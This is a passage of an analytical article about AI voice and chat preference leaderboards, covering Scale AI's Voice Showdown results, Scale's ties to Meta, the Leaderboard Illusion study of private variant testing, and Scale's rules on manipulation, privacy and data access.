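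The table also shows that the Speech Agent Arena's tasks are easier than Sierra's. GPT Realtime completed 89.4% of the Arena's tasks but only 30.4% of Sierra's, so a model that usually succeeds at booking dental appointments may not be able to resolve a disputed telephone bill.

### GPT-5 in the text arena

A model with excellent benchmark scores had already done badly with Scale AI's users. In November 2025, GPT-5 at its default reasoning setting ranked 19th of 22 entries in Scale's text arena after controlling for style. GPT-5 Chat, a version tuned for conversation, tied for first.

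More reasoning seemed to lower GPT-5's ranking, which was 14th at the low setting and 21st at the high one. Scale AI writes that the result was the same without style control, but that overstates it, because the low and default settings then tied for 18th and the high setting came 20th. GPT-5 also did not do noticeably better on coding, which OpenAI had designed it for.

In Scale's follow-up test with annotators, GPT-5 won only 25% of its battles against Gemini 2.5 Flash, excluding ties. Its best result was 53%, against OpenAI's o4-mini. Each figure is based on 55 to 84 battles, so it could be off by more than ten percentage points, but the losses are too consistent to be due to chance.

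Scale AI concludes that doing well on capability benchmarks does not directly translate into doing well with users. That seems right for everyday chat, where few prompts need a model as strong as GPT-5. The benchmarks may still have measured GPT-5's abilities correctly. Scale AI acknowledges that OpenAI had optimised the model for developers, and how an answer reads may not matter in their programs.

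The finding about reasoning doesn't hold consistently for voice. In the Speech Agent Arena in September, callers preferred Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with minimal reasoning by 32 points but GPT-Realtime-2 with high reasoning by 33, and both gaps are within the margin of error. GPT-5 also differs from GPT Realtime 1.5 in that people disliked it both in their own conversations and in an assigned test, whereas GPT Realtime 1.5 did much better when callers had an assigned task.

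### The field at the end of 2026

Artificial Analysis combines four results into one index: spoken reasoning, τ-Voice, callers' preferences and task success. Each counts for a quarter. These were some of the leading models in late November:

| Model | Index | Preference rating | Tasks completed | τ-Voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phonic 1 (High) | 87.1 | 1012 | 92.3% | 79.9% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 86.9 | 1059 | 94.8% | 71.6% |
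| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | 83.2 | 1027 | 87.4% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 82.6 | 966 | 89.1% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 74.5 | 1074 | 93.2% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal | 64.2 | 1089 | 74.6% | 26.2% |

The first two are practically level. Grok Voice 3.0, made by SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), led the index when it came out, as Riley reported. Callers still liked Gemini 3.1 Flash Live best, although it was eight months old and completed the fewest tasks of the six. But there was now a smaller trade-off between pleasantness and reliability, because Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live were within 30 points of the favourite and completed more than 90% of their tasks.

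OpenAI's leading entry is GPT-Live-1, a full-duplex model. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* dates its arrival in ChatGPT to 8 July. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* says it can keep talking while it waits for the text model's result. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* cites an early trial by Speak, a language-learning company, in which interruptions of learners fell by almost 80% compared with older turn-based systems. OpenAI selected this customer's result to promote its own product, but the result concerns the kind of behaviour that Voice Showdown can't yet rank.

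All six models on Voice Showdown's S2S board now have successors from the same companies. *Google Unveils Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* dates the first of these to 26 March, six days after Voice Showdown opened. Grok Voice has gone through at least three further versions, and Alibaba has followed Qwen 3 Omni with Qwen 3.5 Omni and Qwen Audio 3.0. On the Dictate board, Google's Gemini 4 has succeeded Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. At least eight of the eleven launch models therefore have successors. The other three, Gemma 3n, Voxtral Small and Phi-4 Multimodal, only write their answers, so they don't appear in rankings of models that speak.

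In late November, callers still preferred GPT Realtime 1.5 (rated 1000) to the newer GPT-Realtime-2 High (920) and GPT-Realtime-2.1 High (931), although both newer models completed more tasks.

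## Scale's interests, access to the data and manipulation

Scale sells training data and model tests to AI developers, the kind of companies it ranks. Meta, which develops its own models, became a large shareholder in Scale in June 2025.

Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised Scale, puts Meta's investment at $14.35 billion. The usual figure for the stake, 49%, comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). In its accounts for the quarter of the investment, Meta (2025) confirms only that it holds a "non-voting minority" of Scale's equity, and states that it does not have significant influence over Scale's operations. Significant influence is an accounting test that determines how Meta values the shares in its books.

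Meta has no vote as a shareholder, but it has other ties to Scale. Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang is Meta's chief AI officer and also chairs Scale's board, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). Meta is also a major customer, and Wilson Sonsini says the deal would "substantially expand" the business the two companies do together.

Sina Finance lists Meta, the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic and the US Defense Department as Scale's customers. It is less clear how much work Scale still does for Meta's rivals. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) mentions reports that big partners pulled back after the deal. Two months later, according to Newsio (2025), Scale's finance chief said the company was "not captive to Meta" and still worked with all the major AI labs, but would not name any. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*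 (Faisal, 2026) names OpenAI and Google among the labs served by a team that Scale cut in early December. If both were already customers in March, seven of the eleven models in Voice Showdown's launch rankings came from companies that pay Scale.

### What Meta's absence shows

Neither voice leaderboard included a Meta model at launch, so Scale can't have inflated Meta's position there. Scale could still have favoured Meta by leaving out a weak model or by lowering the ratings of Meta's rivals, but there is no evidence that it did either. Meta may simply have had no suitable audio model.

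The text arena provides better evidence of whether Scale AI favors Meta, its new shareholder. It launched three months after the deal with a ranking in which Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tied for last place with OpenAI's o4-mini. Scale AI would probably not have launched with that result if it were trying to please Meta.

Scale's data sales are a more ordinary source of bias. Gosai and colleagues attribute wrong-language answers to a lack of multilingual training data and suggest that more varied recordings would help with noise. They may be right, but Scale sells such data and benefits if developers believe them.

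The people who vote may also have helped train some of the models. If a developer buys answers written or graded by Scale's contributors, its model may learn to suit their tastes. The model would then have an advantage when the same contributors judge it in ChatLab, even if nobody cheats. Scale has not disclosed which of the ranked models were trained on its data.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-known study of how a preference arena can favour some companies is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examined data on 2 million Chatbot Arena battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the arena, and they disclose this interest.

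Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. Chatbot Arena let companies enter unreleased models under false names, see how they scored, and publish only the one they liked best. The researchers counted 27 variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 in early 2025, and another 16 on the arena's leaderboard for images. They found 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates a rating even if the variants are equally good, because each score is partly luck. If a company tests 27 identical copies of a model, each with a margin of error of 20 points, the highest-scoring copy will on average score about 20 points too high. If the variants differ in quality, the company also learns which one the arena's voters prefer.

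Singh and colleagues tried this themselves by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two confidence intervals overlap. The gap was indeed ordinary noise, since chance would produce one at least that large about a quarter of the time. But a company that can pick the higher score benefits from such noise.

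The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replies that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes come in. LMArena's estimate seems closer to the gain from luck alone. It regards any further gain as a real improvement, since the company has found a model that people like more.

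Meta's release of Llama 4 shows the problem with that argument. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Anyone who had chosen Llama 4 because of its rank would have got a different model from the one ranked. The operators then added the downloadable version to the arena.

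#### Data and removals

Singh and colleagues also found that companies received very different amounts of data. Based on the battles their models took part in, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the arena's data and Google received 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. LMArena counters that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, but that figure combines both groups. Singh and colleagues' figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, so the two sides roughly agree on the total. LMArena says it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

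Such data can be valuable. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would do equally well with human voters.

The arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, and its official list of retired models included only 47. Removing models can distort a Bradley-Terry ranking, because models that were never active at the same time can be compared only through shared opponents.

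#### What the arena changed

The arena has since fixed some of this. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it began a public list of retired models on 15 June 2025 and has logged changes to its method since that July. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a privately tested model gets a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on the released version. LMArena had originally planned this label only for cases with more than ten variants.

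But Arena still lets companies test several variants privately, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating settles. Singh and colleagues had asked it to ban retracting scores and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, but Arena did neither.

### Scale's commitments

Scale AI set out its own rules for Showdown in September 2025, citing the work of Singh and colleagues.

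| Commitment | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank only publicly available models | Entries that nobody else can use | Private tests of unreleased models |
| Show every score for at least 30 days | Hiding a bad score soon after it appears | Hiding scores from before a model is listed |
| Give 30 days' notice of removals and list retired models | Silent removals | Closing a whole leaderboard |
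| Give no outsider the votes behind the rankings | Developers training on the votes | Sharing conclusions drawn from the votes |
| Hold back similar data for 60 days | Developers training on the newest data | Providing older data from the same crowd |
| Verify users and allow each one account | One person voting under several names | Several people acting together |

Scale's rule of publishing scores only for public models offers limited protection against manipulation. LMArena had the same rule, which kept unsuccessful private variants hidden. Scale has not said whether developers can test unreleased models on ChatLab. A ban on private testing, or a promise to publish every result, would resolve this concern.

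The 60-day delay keeps developers from tuning a model to this month's questions. It does much less to stop them from tuning it to voters' tastes, such as a preference for long, friendly answers, because those tastes probably won't change much in 60 days.

Developers also receive some data just by taking part. A company that runs its model on its own servers gets a recording of each spoken prompt the model answers. Singh and colleagues made the same point about typed prompts in Chatbot Arena. Scale hosts the open-source voice models itself, but ChatLab uses others through their developers' APIs. These companies don't see the votes, and their agreements with Scale may limit what they do with the recordings. Developers of popular models receive far more recordings than other developers, because at least 95% of voice prompts go only to the model the user chose.

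#### Do the rules cover voice?

Scale's 2025 rules probably cover the voice boards, because they refer broadly to "Showdown preference data" and "our public leaderboards". But Scale wrote the rules six months before the voice boards existed, and Gosai and colleagues neither repeat them nor mention any exceptions.

A clear answer matters more because Gosai and colleagues write in the voice post that Scale analyses each voice separately "to curate tailored insights for model providers". This doesn't break the rule against sharing votes if Scale passes on only its conclusions. But learning which unpopular voice to withdraw can be as useful to a company as the data, and it's unclear whether the 60-day delay applies to such advice.

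Users may benefit too if the company drops a voice they dislike. Giving the advice to some developers and not others would be unfair. Gosai and colleagues do not mention a price or say whether every ranked company gets the same analysis. Scale could avoid the problem by publishing win rates for all 52 model-voice pairs, which would also help users choose a voice.

### Manipulating the votes

Scale AI acknowledges that Showdown "could be subject to manipulation". A developer's employees or fans might try to vote for its models, or someone might pay others to do so.

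Verification makes manipulation harder than on a website where anyone can vote anonymously. It also helps that users can't request a battle. Battles occur on fewer than one in twenty voice prompts, so a person who wanted to cast 100 votes would need to record more than 2,000 prompts. They could choose their own model but not its opponent, and they would have to work out which company's model gave each answer, which is harder because the voice is changed.

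These safeguards work best against one person acting alone. A large group could spread its votes over many verified accounts, and each account would look normal. Scale has not described how it would detect this. Keeping the details private may be sensible, since publishing them could help people evade detection, but Scale could still report how many votes it discards. It also has not said whether people who join from the public waitlist go through the same checks as its contributors.

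### Privacy of recordings

The 2025 privacy rules were written for typed messages. Software removes names, contact details and other personal information, and researchers then work only with the cleaned text. They report results only for groups of at least 100 users.

A recording can reveal who is speaking, where they grew up, roughly how old they are and who else is in the room, even if names have been removed from the transcript. Gosai and colleagues write that Scale's "raw corpus" of recordings makes it possible to study accents, speaking rates and recording environments. Nobody can study an accent from cleaned text, so Scale must be using different rules for audio, at least for this work. It could use software to measure these features without anyone listening, but it hasn't published a rule requiring this.

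The voice post also quotes individual users' comments, including the complaint about the interview with Quest Management. Strangers couldn't identify the writer from that comment, but a colleague might. The 2025 rules don't mention feedback, so Scale may treat it differently from prompts.

A battle also sends the recording to a second model. If that model runs on its developer's servers, a company the user did not choose receives their voice, and perhaps earlier parts of the conversation. Someone who picked Grok Voice to talk about a health problem might not expect OpenAI or Google to receive the question. Users can decline a battle in the text arena, but this keeps their prompt from the second model only if the app waits for their answer before sending it. Neither Scale AI nor Gosai and colleagues explain when the app sends the prompt, how long Scale keeps recordings or whether it includes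 them in the data it sells.

### What outsiders can check

Arena has published its ranking software and some of its votes, so outsiders can recalculate at least part of its results. Scale has released neither votes nor recordings for Voice Showdown. Outsiders can look for inconsistencies in the published figures, such as GPT Realtime 1.5's surprisingly heavy losses to its predecessor, but they can't find out what caused them. They also can't confirm the number of battles, test whether the ratings fit the votes, or check whether Scale left any votes out.

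Scale has a good reason for refusing to share votes, since developers could train on them. But it could publish a table listing only the two models in each battle, their voices, the language, the date, the result, which answer came first and which model was in-flow. This would give developers little to train on and would let anyone recalculate the baseline ratings. Scale could delay the table by 60 days, as it does with similar data. It would first have to relax its rule against sharing, which covers all preference data used in the rankings.

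Checking why models lost is harder. Someone has to hear the recording to find out whether a model misheard a Turkish speaker, or whether an English reply was a mistake. Scale can't safely publish people's voices, but it could let independent researchers listen to a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, with the speakers' consent.
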